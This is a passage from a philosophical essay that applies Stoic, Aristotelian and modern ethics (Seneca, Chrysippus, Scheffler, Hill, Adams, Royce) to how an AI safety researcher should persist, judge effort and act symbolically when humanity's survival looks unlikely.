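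The Stoics used games in much the same way. Chrysippus wrote about a game of catch, and Epictetus described Socrates at his trial as playing a ball game in which the ball was prison, exile and poison. Like a good player, Socrates took care over the game but was indifferent to the ball. Klein counts at least six such comparisons in Epictetus alone, contrary to Julia Annas's objection that ancient sports were violent contests and that ancient writers were never tempted to use them as models of virtue.

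This is a serious answer to Plutarch. The rules of a game determine where to aim, and the Stoics thought nature does the same in life. The researcher aims at survival as a golfer aims at the hole, and she would be playing badly if she took up juggling instead.

It is harder to accept what this implies about the eight billion people. Golfers could agree to aim at a bucket instead of a hole, and nothing would be lost. The researcher can't replace survival with another target, and the obvious explanation is that it matters a great deal whether people live. The Stoic view is similarly hard to accept in medicine. According to Klein, a Stoic would say that a doctor who desires to cure her patient has a pathological motive, and that if she were fully rational, she would do everything in her power to cure him without desiring that he recover. Most patients would probably prefer a doctor who wants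 them to recover. Aristotle's position is closer to common sense. He thought that a doctor can't decide to heal someone, because that isn't up to her, but she can rationally wish for it.

A non-Stoic also has an easier way out of Carneades's dilemma, because she needn't justify everything she does by her own happiness. She can accept two ends, humanity's survival and working well, and hold that both are good. She then aims at the target because hitting it would be very good, and if the wind takes the arrow, she can still truthfully say that she shot well. But if she misses, she can't expect the complete calm that the Stoics promised, because she will have lost something that mattered.

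### "Unless something prevents it"

The Stoics also made plans in a way that allowed for failure. In the fourth book of *On Benefits*, Seneca says that the wise man undertakes everything with a reservation, "if nothing happens to prevent it". In *On Tranquillity of Mind*, he gives the examples of a man who will sail unless something happens, and who will become a praetor, a senior Roman official, unless something gets in the way. Seneca concludes that nothing happens to such a person contrary to his expectation, because he had allowed for the possibility that things wouldn't turn out as he wished.

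Seneca still expected people to put up with some unpleasantness to carry out a plan. Later in the same book he says he will go to a dinner because he promised to, even if it is cold, but not if it is snowing. The researcher could draw a similar line by stopping if the company withdraws her access to its system, since she then couldn't finish the audit, but continuing if the audit only becomes boring.

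Scholars disagree about what the reservation attaches to. Brad Inwood's *Ethics and Human Action in Early Stoicism* (1985) makes it part of the impulse. The wise person's impulse is to sail unless something prevents it, so a storm that closes the harbour doesn't frustrate her impulse. Tad Brennan's "Reservation in Stoic Ethics" (2000) argues against conditional impulses of this kind. On his account, roughly, the impulse is ordinary, and the reservation lies in the beliefs that accompany it, including the belief that her plan may fail. When she hears about the storm, she changes her plan as anyone else would.

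The two readings describe the researcher's aim differently when her chance of success is 1%. If her impulse is conditional, she aims to help humanity survive unless something prevents it, and she thinks it 99% likely that something will. Nothing can frustrate an aim like that, but she could adopt almost any aim on the same terms, including swimming the Atlantic. If Brennan is right, she aims at survival itself and believes she will probably fail. This reading protects her less from disappointment but describes her situation better.

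A reservation is also more useful in a smaller plan. If she tells herself that she will finish the audit by March unless the company withdraws access, she has named an obstacle. She can estimate how likely it is and ask a second company for access in case the first withdraws it. When she adds "unless something prevents it" to the goal of humanity's survival, the phrase covers so many obstacles that it doesn't help her prepare for any of them.

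### If she knew that the cause was lost

In *Discourses* 2.6, Epictetus quotes Chrysippus on how far this acceptance should go. Chrysippus says that as long as it is unclear what comes next, he will hold to whatever is better suited to getting the things that accord with nature. But if he knew that he was fated to be ill now, he would have an impulse towards illness, just as a foot, if it had a mind, would have an impulse to get muddy.

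The researcher can use the first half of this. Even at 99%, humanity's survival is still uncertain, and her 99% is partly a guess. Chrysippus doesn't give any odds at which a person should stop preferring health and start welcoming illness, so he would presumably have her keep selecting survival whether its chance is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

The odds still affect what she should do. A man with a 99% chance of dying has good reason to take a medicine that is cheap and harmless. If it would make his last month miserable, he might reasonably refuse it while still preferring health to illness. So Chrysippus gives her a reason not to change sides, but doesn't settle how much of her life she should spend on a 1% chance.

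The second half of Chrysippus's rule is much less attractive. If she learned that extinction was certain, by his rule she should want it. He could accept this because he thought that a rational and benevolent god arranges everything for the good of the whole, much as a foot gets muddy because the person has somewhere to go. Someone who doesn't believe in such a god has no reason to think that extinction would serve any larger purpose. If she knew it was coming, she would have good reason to stop trying to prevent it and go home to her family, but no reason to want it. The danger is that she might mistake a confident forecast for certain knowledge and accept a disaster that people could still prevent.

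### What Sabien keeps of the outcome

Sabien (2023), in *A Way To Be Okay*, reaches a similar position from his experience with schoolchildren. He often tells them it is a bad idea to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A child who won't feel settled until her parents admit that they mistreated her may wait forever, because they can refuse. Many children don't realise they can choose a different benchmark, and Sabien finds that they often choose one once he explains this. He treats extinction the same way, so his own victory condition is to have done his best. He calls this "a sort of Stoic mentality".

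Sabien supports this with a theory of motivation that he calls somewhat obscure, which holds that people feel all right only if they have a plan and expect it to succeed. If someone's plan requires another thirty years of life and she comes to expect a catastrophe in ten, she may become depressed, search frantically for another plan, or deceive herself about the danger. If her plan is to do her best, she can still expect to carry it out. Sabien finds the theory fairly compelling but offers no evidence for it, though it would explain why changing the victory condition has helped him.

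In other respects Sabien is much less of a Stoic than he sounds. He badly wants to live, thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child's twelfth birthday, and says he has grieved over it. He thinks the world would be better if humanity survived and that its extinction would be a very large tragedy, whereas a strict Stoic would say only that humanity had failed to obtain a preferred indifferent. Sabien therefore has two ends, which Carneades said the Stoics couldn't admit to having.

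The outcome still guides what he does. He gives AI extra weight because he thinks it matters more than anything else, and he tries to create opportunities to help as well as waiting for them. He just no longer judges himself by the outcome. His reason is partly practical, since he expects that staking his identity on success would make him erratic and perhaps hopelessly depressed, and so less likely to help.

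Sabien also counts the good that happens before the final outcome. Girls in Afghanistan went to school for nearly twenty years before the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Whether or not the occupation was worth it, he says, those years happened and those lives were better. In his view, today would not have been a waste even if everyone died tomorrow. The researcher could apply this reasoning to an audit that made a system safer to use for five years, even if a different system killed everyone in the sixth.

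The riskiest part of Sabien's essay is about what he calls fabricated options, which are courses of action that only seem to have been possible. He thinks people often torment themselves for not having given more when they had nothing more to give, and that they lost nothing by failing to take a step nobody could have taken. He is surely right that this happens, and he acknowledges that many people need the opposite lesson. But someone who is tired and wants to stop will find it hard to tell whether carrying on is impossible or merely unpleasant.

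### When trying becomes the goal

*Trying to Try* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had attacked a very similar victory condition more than fourteen years earlier. It starts with Yoda, the old teacher in the *Star Wars* films, telling his pupil to do or not do, because "there is no try". Yudkowsky had once thought this stupid, since no plan is certain to work. He changed his mind when he considered what happens to people who make trying their goal.

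Someone who sets out to flip a switch looks for the plan most likely to work, while someone who sets out only to *try* to flip it needs just a plan that might work. Trying to build a successful company is likewise much easier than building one. A person who wants only to try to make a million dollars can spend her last dollar after lunch on a lottery ticket and say she used all her available resources, if she never counted the lunch money as available. Yudkowsky concludes that if trying our hardest is all we are trying to do, "almost any effort will serve to convince us" that we have done it. He wants people to ask what needs to be done instead of what they can do.

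Yudkowsky's claim is about human psychology. He says the two goals should be equivalent for an AI planning how to plan, but they differ in people because we find it far easier to believe that we have maximized our chance of success than that we will succeed. He argues from examples rather than experiments, so it's hard to know how often people fool themselves like this, though most readers will probably recognise the lottery ticket example.

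Several of his first readers disagreed. One had tried to become a historian, given up, and then become a mathematician. He thought it would have been foolish to sacrifice sleep and everything else to the first attempt, because many projects deserve only a half-hearted try. Another said that it felt dishonest to announce "I will do X" when success was unlikely. That objection is serious for someone with a 1% chance of success, because if she promised to save humanity, she would be saying something she believes is false. But she can aim at a result without predicting it, just as an archer can aim carefully at a target that is almost out of range and still say that she expects to miss.

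*there is no try*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends avoiding the word "try" for a few weeks for almost the opposite reason, which is to put success in the background. Someone who says she is trying to solve a maths problem already has failure in mind. The post suggests she say instead that she is pursuing a promising line of inquiry, has two others if it leads nowhere, and will ask for help if all three fail. This also addresses much of Yudkowsky's worry, because a person who has already said what she will do when her first plan fails can't so easily stop after buying the ticket.

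### Four weeks or six

Suppose that the researcher has spent four weeks looking for a dangerous flaw in an AI system. She has run every test on the usual list and worked late most nights, and she has found nothing. She could spend two more weeks reading the system's logs by hand, which is very dull, and she thinks this would give her a 15% chance of finding a flaw. If she found one, it would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points, which on the earlier figures is worth 800,000 lives. The two weeks are therefore worth

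0.15 × 800,000 = 120,000 lives in expectation.

If her goal is to have done her best, she could easily stop now. Her colleagues would all agree that she had worked hard, and she could tell herself that a six-week audit was never realistic. If her goal is to find the flaw, her late nights don't matter, and she has to compare reading the logs with whatever else she could do in the time. If the best alternative is worth 80,000 lives, she should read the logs.

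Aiming at the result doesn't always require more effort. If two weeks on another project would be worth 160,000 lives, she should leave the logs alone. She should also stop if she is too tired to notice the flaw. Someone who wanted above all to be sure she had done her best might carry on in both cases, because stopping would feel like giving up.

A Stoic would answer that a researcher who stops because the logs are dull has misunderstood the archer analogy. An archer who lowers his bow because his arm aches, when he still has arrows and a target, hasn't shot well. Antipater's second definition requires a person to do everything in her power to obtain the result, constantly and without deviating. By that standard, the researcher has failed at her own end, not just at reaching the outcome. Sabien could say the same, since he counts on himself to do what he can and "no less than that". If doing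 her best means doing whatever gives humanity the best chance, she has to read the logs to meet either goal.

This reply is right about what the standard requires. But she also has to apply the standard to herself, at the end of four tiring weeks, when she would like to go home. An archer who wants to hit the target can check where the arrow went, but one who only wants to have shot well has to rely on his own judgment. So does Irvine's tennis player, who aims to play as well as she can.

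The researcher will never learn whether her audit helped humanity to survive, so she can't use the goal of survival to check whether she is fooling herself about how much effort was enough. For that she needs nearer goals that she can tell if she has missed.

Before she begins the audit, for example, she could ask a colleague to hide ten flaws in a copy of the system. Finding all ten wouldn't prove she has done enough, since the real flaw may be of a kind that nobody thought to plant. But if she finds only five, she knows that her best so far hasn't been good enough, however hard she worked, and she still has time to read the logs.

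## Whether virtue keeps its worth when everything is lost

Suppose the researcher spends twenty years finding the planted flaws, reading the logs and reporting what she learns, and the catastrophe comes anyway. She can say that she did her best, as Sabien recommends, but she may still wonder whether she lived a good life.

Ancient philosophers gave two answers that people easily confuse. Aristotle thought that courage and honesty keep their worth in defeat, but that a great enough disaster can still spoil a person's life. The Stoics made the much stronger claim that virtue alone is enough for a good life, so no disaster can spoil the life of someone who has it. This claim is called the sufficiency of virtue. Someone who says the work was worth doing whatever happens usually needs only Aristotle's view.

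### How the Stoics argued that virtue is enough

The Stoics took the main idea from Plato's *Euthydemus* (in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924), in which Socrates asks a boy called Cleinias what makes people happy. Socrates argues that owning good things can't be enough, because a carpenter gains nothing from tools and wood if he never builds anything. The carpenter also needs the knowledge to use them rightly, because using them badly is worse than leaving them alone. A fool does less harm when he is poor and weak, since he does less of everything. Socrates concludes that wealth, health and beauty are worth nothing in themselves, and that only wisdom is good and only ignorance bad.

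Socrates even argues that wise people don't need luck, because wisdom never goes wrong in its results. The Stoics couldn't accept that part, since their archer can shoot perfectly and still lose the arrow to the wind. But they kept the argument about use, and Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, reports their version. Together with Cato's speech in *Book III* of Cicero's *De Finibus*, it gives roughly this argument:

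1. A good thing always benefits the person who has it and never harms her.
2. If she can use something badly, it can harm her.
3. People can use everything except virtue badly, including health, wealth and life itself.
4. Nobody can use virtue badly, because virtue includes knowing how to use everything else.
5. So virtue is the only good and, by similar reasoning, vice is the only evil.
6. A person is happy if she has what is good and is free from what is evil.
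7. So a virtuous person is happy, whatever else happens to her.

In the last book of *De Finibus*, Cicero grants that if virtue is the only good, Zeno is perfectly consistent in saying that virtue needs nothing else, but he leaves open whether virtue is the only good. The Stoics' case for that claim rests on the premise that a good thing can never do harm. According to Diogenes Laertius, they argued that good things benefit and don't injure, just as hot things warm and don't cool.

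It isn't clear why health's capacity to do harm should stop it from being a good. An antibiotic harms at the wrong dose, but a doctor would still call it good for a patient who gets the right one. If health makes a fool more dangerous to himself, it isn't good for everybody, but it may still be good for a wise person. Plato has Socrates say nearly this just before his conclusion, when he remarks that health and wealth are greater goods than their opposites if wisdom guides them. On that view, a wise person is better off healthy than ill. Cato denies this and says that wisdom with health is worth no more than wisdom alone. Posidonius, one of the most famous Stoics of Cicero's time, disagreed with his own school and counted health and wealth as goods.

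A strict Stoic could answer that when a wise person uses her health well, the goodness lies entirely in how she uses it. Suppose two researchers are equally skilled and honest. One finishes an audit in time to prevent a catastrophe, and the other finishes a week too late because a courier lost a hard drive. Both used what they had equally well, so for the Stoic the first case contains nothing good that the second lacks. He can call the first outcome "preferred", but he still has to deny that it is better in the strict sense. Most people would sooner reject the claim that goodness lies entirely in the use than accept this conclusion.

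Cato has another argument for the same conclusion. Whatever is good deserves praise, and whatever deserves praise is honourable, so only honourable things are good. He expects people to deny the first premise, so he defends it in steps: good things are desirable, desirable things please us, we esteem what pleases us, and we praise what we esteem. This defence fails because good eyesight pleases people who have it, but nobody praises them for it.

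### Priam

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle agrees with much of what the Stoics would later say. He considers virtuous activity the main thing in a happy life, and more lasting than even scientific knowledge. A good person makes the best of her circumstances, as a shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the hides he has. But Aristotle thinks a happy life also needs some luck. Small misfortunes don't change whether a life is happy, while great and repeated ones "crush and disfigure" it, because they cause pain and prevent a person from doing many of the things that made it good.

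Aristotle's example is Priam, the last king of Troy, who had a long and prosperous life until the Greeks sacked his city and killed or enslaved his family. Aristotle says a good man in Priam's position never becomes miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or base, but nobody could call him blessed. He feels the pain of his misfortunes but bears them well through greatness of soul, and this shows his nobility. In Homer's *Iliad*, Priam goes by night to the tent of Achilles, who has killed his son Hector, and kisses Achilles' hands to get the body back, which is a fine thing to do but doesn't make up for losing Hector.

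Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, also remarks that no one would call a virtuous man happy amid the worst sufferings "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". The Stoics did maintain it, and in Cicero's dialogue Cato says that the wise man stays happy on the rack, which he argues is possible only if pain isn't an evil. In the last book, another speaker, Piso, looks for a middle way. He says that if Polycrates, the tyrant of Samos, had been wise, he wouldn't have been miserable even when he was crucified. The crucifixion would have been a great evil, but his virtue would have outweighed it.

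Suppose the researcher fails and everyone dies. A strict Stoic could say that her life was happy and had lost nothing good. Piso could call it happy, though less happy than it might have been. On Aristotle's view, one could say that she had acted well, and that this remains true, but that something terrible had happened to her life as well as to everyone else's.

However, she probably isn't entitled to the Stoic statement, because the Stoics recognised no state between virtue and vice. Cato compares a person who is making moral progress to a drowning man just below the surface, who can no more breathe than a man at the bottom. According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics said that a traveller one furlong from Canopus, a town in Egypt, is no more in Canopus than one a hundred furlongs away. They thought that wise people were extremely rare, if there had ever been any. By their standard, a researcher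 who is honest on most days and lazy on some is wretched whether or not humanity survives. Since the strict doctrine protects only people who are already perfect, she has to turn to Aristotle's school, which recognised a state of moral improvement, if she wants her ordinary decency to count for something.

Aristotle's view doesn't fit her case perfectly either. Priam lived to see Troy fall, while an AI catastrophe might kill everyone in a day, leaving the researcher no time to grieve. It would also cut her life short, and Aristotle thought happiness takes a complete life. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he also considers whether the fortunes of people's descendants can affect them after death. He calls it "a very unfriendly doctrine" to say that they make no difference, but concludes that the difference is too small to make a happy life unhappy. But he was thinking of the fortunes of a family.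 He believed that the human species had always existed and always would, so he had no reason to ask how its end would affect the lives that came before.

### The Stoic end of the world

The Stoics believed that the world would end. Diogenes Laertius reports their doctrine that God, at fixed intervals, absorbs everything into himself and then makes the world again, with only fire in between. Everyone dies and every book and city disappears, but the Stoics who believed this didn't think it made virtue pointless.

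In the ninth of his letters to his friend Lucilius, *On Philosophy and Friendship*, Seneca uses the fire to describe how a wise man would live without friends, in prison or on a deserted shore. Seneca says his life would be like Jupiter's when the world dissolves, the gods merge into one and nature rests for a while. Jupiter withdraws into himself and his own thoughts, and the wise man can do the same. The wise man wants as many friends as he can get, but he doesn't need them to be happy, because the highest good comes entirely from within.

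In another letter, *On Philosophers and Kings*, Seneca says that Jupiter is superior to a good man only in that his goodness lasts longer, and that a wise man doesn't value himself less because his life is short. Cato defends this by arguing that if the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, more shoes or bigger ones are no better, and likewise a happy life is no more desirable for lasting longer. The argument is plausible for a single act, since the researcher who tells her employer an unwelcome truth isn't any more honest if humanity goes on for another million years. It is less plausible for a whole life, because extra shoes are useless to people with only two feet, but a woman who dies at 35 would have had plenty to do with another fifty years.

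The comparison with Jupiter also leaves out what makes human extinction so bad. Jupiter survives the fire and remakes the world, and several Stoics thought the next world would repeat this one in every detail. If AI kills everyone, the researcher won't be there to withdraw into her thoughts, and nobody will start humanity again. Even a sole survivor would have no one to be just or generous to. So the Stoics' calm about the fire is weak evidence that anyone could have good reasons to be calm about extinction.

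They also didn't think it allowed anyone to neglect the future. Cato mentions a popular line of Greek verse whose speaker doesn't care if the earth burns once he is dead. Cato says people find this wicked and inhuman, and infers that we ought to look after later generations for their own sake.

### Whether the ethics needs a providential god

The Stoics thought a rational god arranged everything, including the fire. Modern readers who don't believe in this god must decide how much of Stoic ethics they can keep. The researcher has already lost Chrysippus's reason for welcoming extinction if it became certain, and she may also have to give up the claim that virtue is sufficient for happiness.

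Julia Annas argues in *The Morality of Happiness* (1993) that the Stoics established their ethics by reasoning about virtue and happiness in terms any thoughtful person could follow, and that their account of the universe then deepened the understanding of people who had already accepted the ethics. Lawrence Becker's *A New Stoicism* (1998) works out what the school might have taught if it had survived and kept up with modern science. Becker drops the divine plan, so following nature means, roughly, getting the facts right before deciding what to do. He understands virtue as the perfection of a person's ability to deliberate and act. Since people use this ability in pursuing anything at all, they have reason to perfect it whatever else they want.

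John Cooper disagreed with Annas in a commentary on her book and in "Eudaimonism, the Appeal to Nature, and 'Moral Duty' in Stoicism" (1996). In his view, roughly, the Stoics gave virtue its unique status because a virtuous person's reason agrees with the reason that governs the universe. Someone who gives up the idea of a governing reason can still show that virtue is important, but she no longer has adequate grounds for saying that nothing else is good.

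Both sides can find support in *Book III*. Cato starts from the behaviour of infants and argues, without mentioning the gods, that virtue is the only good. He brings in divine government only later, to explain why people should put the common interest before their own. Annas would expect this order. But near the end Cato says that nobody can judge truly what is good and bad without knowing the whole plan of nature and the life of the gods. Plutarch also quotes Chrysippus as saying that there is no better way to approach the theory of good and evil than from universal nature and the government of the world. Cooper's reading therefore seems stronger as history, at least for Chrysippus.

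Becker could still be right that a modern Stoic can do without the god. His argument gives the researcher a good reason to care about her judgment and steadiness, because she needs them for every aim she has. But people also need to breathe to do anything, and nobody concludes that breathing is the only good. To show that virtue is sufficient for a good life, Becker also needs to show that a life can still be good after everything else is lost. That is very hard to believe when the loss includes the deaths of eight billion people, unless one thinks, as the ancient Stoics did, that whatever happens is best for the whole.

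If this is right, a researcher who doesn't believe in providence should give up the claim that virtue is sufficient, but she can still hold that virtue has worth of its own, since that never depended on providence.

### If nobody lives after us

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) challenges even the weaker claim. The book is about the "collective afterlife", his term for the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might stop, since the cure could take longer than humanity has left. Scheffler suspects that people would also lose interest in art and scholarship, and perhaps even in some everyday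 pleasures.

In the asteroid case, people might be grieving only for children and friends who would die young. So Scheffler adds another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one dies early but human beings have become infertile. He thinks many people would still become listless and despairing, and concludes that we depend more than we realise on the existence of people we will never meet.

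This could mean that the value of the researcher's conduct depends on humanity outliving her. Some of it plainly does, because an audit is meant to make a system safer, and if everyone dies next month, most of the point of the audit is gone. But she may also have sat with a frightened colleague through a bad night, or refused to lie about a result. She did neither for a future benefit, so it's hard to see how an asteroid that killed everyone could take away what was good about those acts.

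Harry Frankfurt, replying to Scheffler in the same volume, thinks that many things, such as music and friendship, would stay valuable for their own sake. Susan Wolf, who also replies, suggests that people who faced the end together might come to see that comforting and caring for one another was still worth doing. She also raises a puzzle using the film *Annie Hall*, in which a boy called Alvy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart, and audiences laugh at him. If extinction in billions of years is no reason to stop doing homework, it isn't obvious why extinction next month should make everything worthless.

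A Stoic would add that Scheffler describes how people would feel, and people can be wrong about value. That's fair, but the Stoics can't prove the first premise of their own argument from anything more basic, so they too have to appeal to what seems true on reflection. If nearly everyone who thinks carefully about an empty earth finds it a terrible loss, that counts against a theory on which nothing good has been lost.

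Scheffler's cases also differ from the researcher's because the people in them know that the end is certain, while she thinks humanity has a 1% chance of surviving. If he is right that so much of what people value depends on others living after them, she has even more reason to work on that 1%. An approaching asteroid would make cancer research pointless because of this dependence, and deflecting the asteroid would be very worthwhile for the same reason.

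### Courage and rashness

Whether she should keep going also depends on whether persistence at such odds is a virtue. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle places courage between cowardice, which is too much fear, and rashness, which is too much confidence. A brave person fears the right things, for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time.

Cato claims that anyone who considers death an evil must fear it, and infers that nobody could be brave if pain and death were evils. Aristotle had already taken the opposite view, that brave people feel fear and stand firm because it is noble to do so. He says that the better and happier someone's life is, the more it will pain him to die, because he has more to lose, and that he may be all the braver for it. So the researcher doesn't have to persuade herself that eight billion deaths are not an evil before she can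 face the danger well.

Aristotle also describes people who only look brave. Some are hopeful because they have often won before, and they run away when things turn out differently. Professional soldiers hold their ground while they think they have the advantage but are the first to flee when the danger becomes too great, whereas citizen soldiers stay and die at their posts. Someone who came into AI safety expecting to win might behave like the professionals once the forecasts got worse. But leaving isn't always cowardly. Aristotle has no objection to a general who moves his troops to where they are useful, and she might have found a cause in which she could do more good.

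Aristotle sets no odds below which persistence becomes rash. He says that people who are deliberating give up when they come upon something impossible, but try if it appears possible. So the researcher may continue with a 1% chance of success, but she needs practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in particular circumstances. In the sixth book, Aristotle says that virtue gives a person the right aim and practical wisdom the right steps towards it. A firefighter who goes into a burning house with a one-in-ten chance of finding a child alive may be brave. He would be rash to go into the same house if a neighbour had told him that the family was on holiday.

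For the researcher, the equivalent of going in without asking the neighbour might be to publish something she hasn't checked. Say she receives a leaked document which suggests that a company hid a failed safety test. She would lose her job for publishing it, so it would take nerve. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the document is genuine, in which case publishing it would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.02 percentage points. If it is a forgery, it will discredit her and her colleagues and lower that chance by 0.03. The expected effect is

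0.4 × 0.02 − 0.6 × 0.03 = −0.01 percentage points,

or a loss of 800,000 lives on the earlier figures. If she could find out in two weeks whether the document was genuine, and publish only if it was, the expected effect would be 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 percentage points, a gain of 640,000 lives. She risks her job in both cases, but only by checking first does she act with practical wisdom.

People who expect to lose are especially likely to skip the checking, because they feel they have nothing left to lose. This is a mistake when the chance of success is 1%, because that chance is worth 80 million lives in expectation and a reckless act can reduce it.

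Calling the researcher brave stretches Aristotle's word a little. He thought that courage in the strict sense is about death in battle, where a person can fight or die nobly, and he doubted that a man on a sinking ship can do either. The researcher can do more than the man on the ship, but most of what she risks is her career and her peace of mind, not her life.

### Frodo and the writer

aysja (2026), in *Solemn Courage*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a recent account of this kind of persistence from someone who writes about AI risk. aysja is working on a book that is supposed to help reduce the danger, and every so often can't remember why. The sentences look small, and it seems unlikely that anyone will listen. When these doubts pass, aysja still believes that everyone may die and that the book may not help. The outcomes matter, aysja writes, but the motivation comes from somewhere simpler,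 which is seeing a problem and deciding to have a go at fixing it.

The model for this is Frodo, the hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings* who sets out for the enemy's country of Mordor to destroy a powerful ring. He grew up in the peaceful Shire, and he learns that all of it could perish. aysja calls such a discovery "metaphysical heartbreak", and reports feeling it as a child on realising that everyone dies, as a teenager on grasping what physics implies, and again over AI. At the council that decides what to do about the ring, Frodo could have kept quiet and told himself that the Shire was safer in more experienced hands. aysja admires him for seeing the danger clearly and taking on the task anyway.

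In *Solemn Courage*, aysja doesn't claim that virtue is sufficient. aysja wishes none of this had happened and is plainly grieving over what people may lose, whereas Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoic wise man never grieves. aysja is much closer to Aristotle's good person, who feels the pain and bears it. aysja also focuses mostly on the Shire and what it stands for, and much less on being courageous.

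The essay is less clear about how far the odds matter. aysja writes that the hobbits will go because there is a chance to save the Shire, which is a good reason. But aysja also writes that they will go no matter what the chance of success is. Taken literally, that includes no chance at all, but aysja presumably means that a low chance wouldn't stop them.

aysja also says that the writing isn't part of a plan worked out backwards from success. This may be a healthy way to get through a bad afternoon at the desk, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to write a book or do something else. Before Frodo volunteers, the council has discussed hiding the ring, using it and sending it over the sea, and has found a reason against each. So other people had done much of the practical reasoning for him. A writer or researcher without such a council has to do it herself or find colleagues who will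 argue with her.

Frodo's journey also ends less nobly than it begins. At the edge of the fire he claims the ring for himself, and the quest succeeds only because Gollum bites it off his hand and falls in. By persisting, Frodo got the ring to a place where an accident could destroy it. People working on a cause that will probably fail sometimes hope for similar luck. That hope isn't foolish, because luck can only help a project that still exists. But no author is arranging an accident for the researcher, as Tolkien did for Frodo.

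aysja wrote the first draft while falling ill with long covid. As the illness took over, it began to seem impossible ever to have had courage, because "courage requires capacity", and at some moments giving up completely felt like the only option. Remembering Frodo helped, though slowly. This bears on the Stoic argument, which protects a virtuous person against everything except the loss of her virtue. Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics disagreed about whether that could happen. Cleanthes, the second head of the school, thought that nobody can lose virtue once she has it, while Chrysippus thought that drunkenness or melancholy could take it away. Panaetius and Posidonius went further and said that a good life also requires health, strength and something to live on.

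What happened to aysja fits the views of Chrysippus and Panaetius better than those of Cleanthes. So if the researcher is becoming depressed, even a Stoic could tell her to see a doctor without having to argue that recovery would make her more useful to the cause.

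## Acting to stand for something rather than to succeed

aysja's hobbits leave home because they have a chance of saving the Shire. The researcher will sometimes have to choose when she has no chance of changing anything. Suppose her company is going to release a new AI system on Friday and asks her to sign a statement that it passed every safety test. It failed two of them. If she refuses, her manager will sign instead, and the release will go ahead at the same hour. She may still feel that she has to refuse, although she can't name anyone who would be better off for it.

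People often say that someone is taking a stand when she acts to side with something she values, such as honesty or the safety of strangers, even if the act does nothing to bring that thing about. A person working on a cause that will probably fail needs to know how much weight to give such symbolic reasons, because many single acts within the cause are hopeless even though the cause as a whole isn't.

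### Protest without hope of results

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1991, first published in 1979), the American philosopher Thomas Hill considers people who protest against a serious injustice with no reasonable hope of ending it, preventing another or touching anybody's conscience. Protesting may put them at risk, and in the long run it may do other people as much harm as good. Some observers still admire them and feel that one can't stand silently by. Others call the protest foolish and suspect that the protesters just want to be, or look, morally pure. Hill finds the critics' view easy enough to understand, since it comes from judging acts by their probable consequences, but the admirers' view is harder to explain.

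One explanation is that the researcher's refusal has consequences that the critics have missed. It might encourage a junior colleague to refuse something next year, or keep her in the habit of honesty. Sometimes this is true, and then her act isn't merely symbolic. But the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay in *Moral Luck* (1981), complains that people on both sides of such debates treat a neglected possibility as if it were probable. He thinks they are looking for a consequentialist argument for a feeling that never depended on consequences. Even if the researcher knew that no colleague would ever hear of her refusal, she would probably still feel that she should refuse.

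Another way is to say that she has a duty to protest, whatever the outcome. A follower of Kant might well say this about refusing to sign the statement, since signing it would be a lie. The argument works less well for protest in general. There is far more injustice than anyone could denounce in a lifetime, so nobody could carry out a duty to denounce all of it. People who admire a protester for risking her job also tend to think she did more than she had to.

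Hill's own explanation, roughly, is that a person can have good reason to dissociate herself from an evil even when she can't stop it. This fits the researcher's case, because she works for the company and the public will assume that its safety staff agree with what it says about safety. If she keeps quiet, she lets people go on assuming it. A stranger who has never dealt with the company has nothing to dissociate himself from, so he has much less reason to speak. The same idea explains why private disapproval may not be enough, since signing puts her name to the statement even if she tells herself that she disagrees.

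She also can't dissociate herself from the release just by saying that she does. Someone who denounces it and then collects her launch bonus is still taking part in it.

### Being for something

Robert Adams, an American philosopher of religion, focuses more on what a person stands for than on what she turns away from. His *Symbolic Value* (1997) begins with martyrs. "Martyr" comes from the Greek for a witness, and a martyr testifies to something she believes. Unlike other witnesses, she suffers substantially for doing so. Adams wants to explain why religious traditions have cared so much about professions of faith and ritual, which modern readers may find puzzling.

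Adams gives a more general answer in his book *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), summarized in *Précis of finite and infinite goods* (2002). For him, the centre of ethical life is "being for the good", which means loving and admiring what is excellent, and this comes before questions about which acts are right. People can often do very little for the things they love, but even when they are helpless, they can stand for the good through symbolic acts. Adams (2003) regards consequentialism as inadequate for people in that position.

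Suppose the researcher has a dying friend who no longer knows who is in the room. She visits anyway and holds his hand. She isn't making his life better in any way he can notice, and she isn't dissociating herself from any evil, so Hill's idea doesn't explain why the visit is worth making. Adams can say that she is on her friend's side, and that visiting him is a fuller way of being on his side than thinking fondly of him at home.

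A consequentialist could reply that he doesn't object to a gesture from someone who is truly helpless, because that person gives up nothing by making it. He and Adams would disagree about whether the gesture is worth anything, but they would give different advice only if it required giving something up. Adams also identifies the highest good with God, so a religious reader can think that God sees the visit. If the researcher isn't religious, she has to believe that it is good to be on her friend's side even if nobody ever knows, as most people who have sat with a dying friend probably do.

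### Loyalty to a defeated cause

The researcher's refusal and her hospital visit are each over in a day, but Josiah Royce (1908), in *The Philosophy of Loyalty*, writes about people who stay with a defeated cause for years or even generations. By loyalty he means willing and thorough devotion to a cause that unites many people. His examples include the Irish and the Poles, who stayed loyal to nations that no longer governed themselves, and ancient Israel, whose tribes were united only briefly under David and Solomon. The prophets kept the lost kingdom as an ideal, and Royce thinks their hopes of restoring it grew into a belief that righteousness would one day triumph everywhere.

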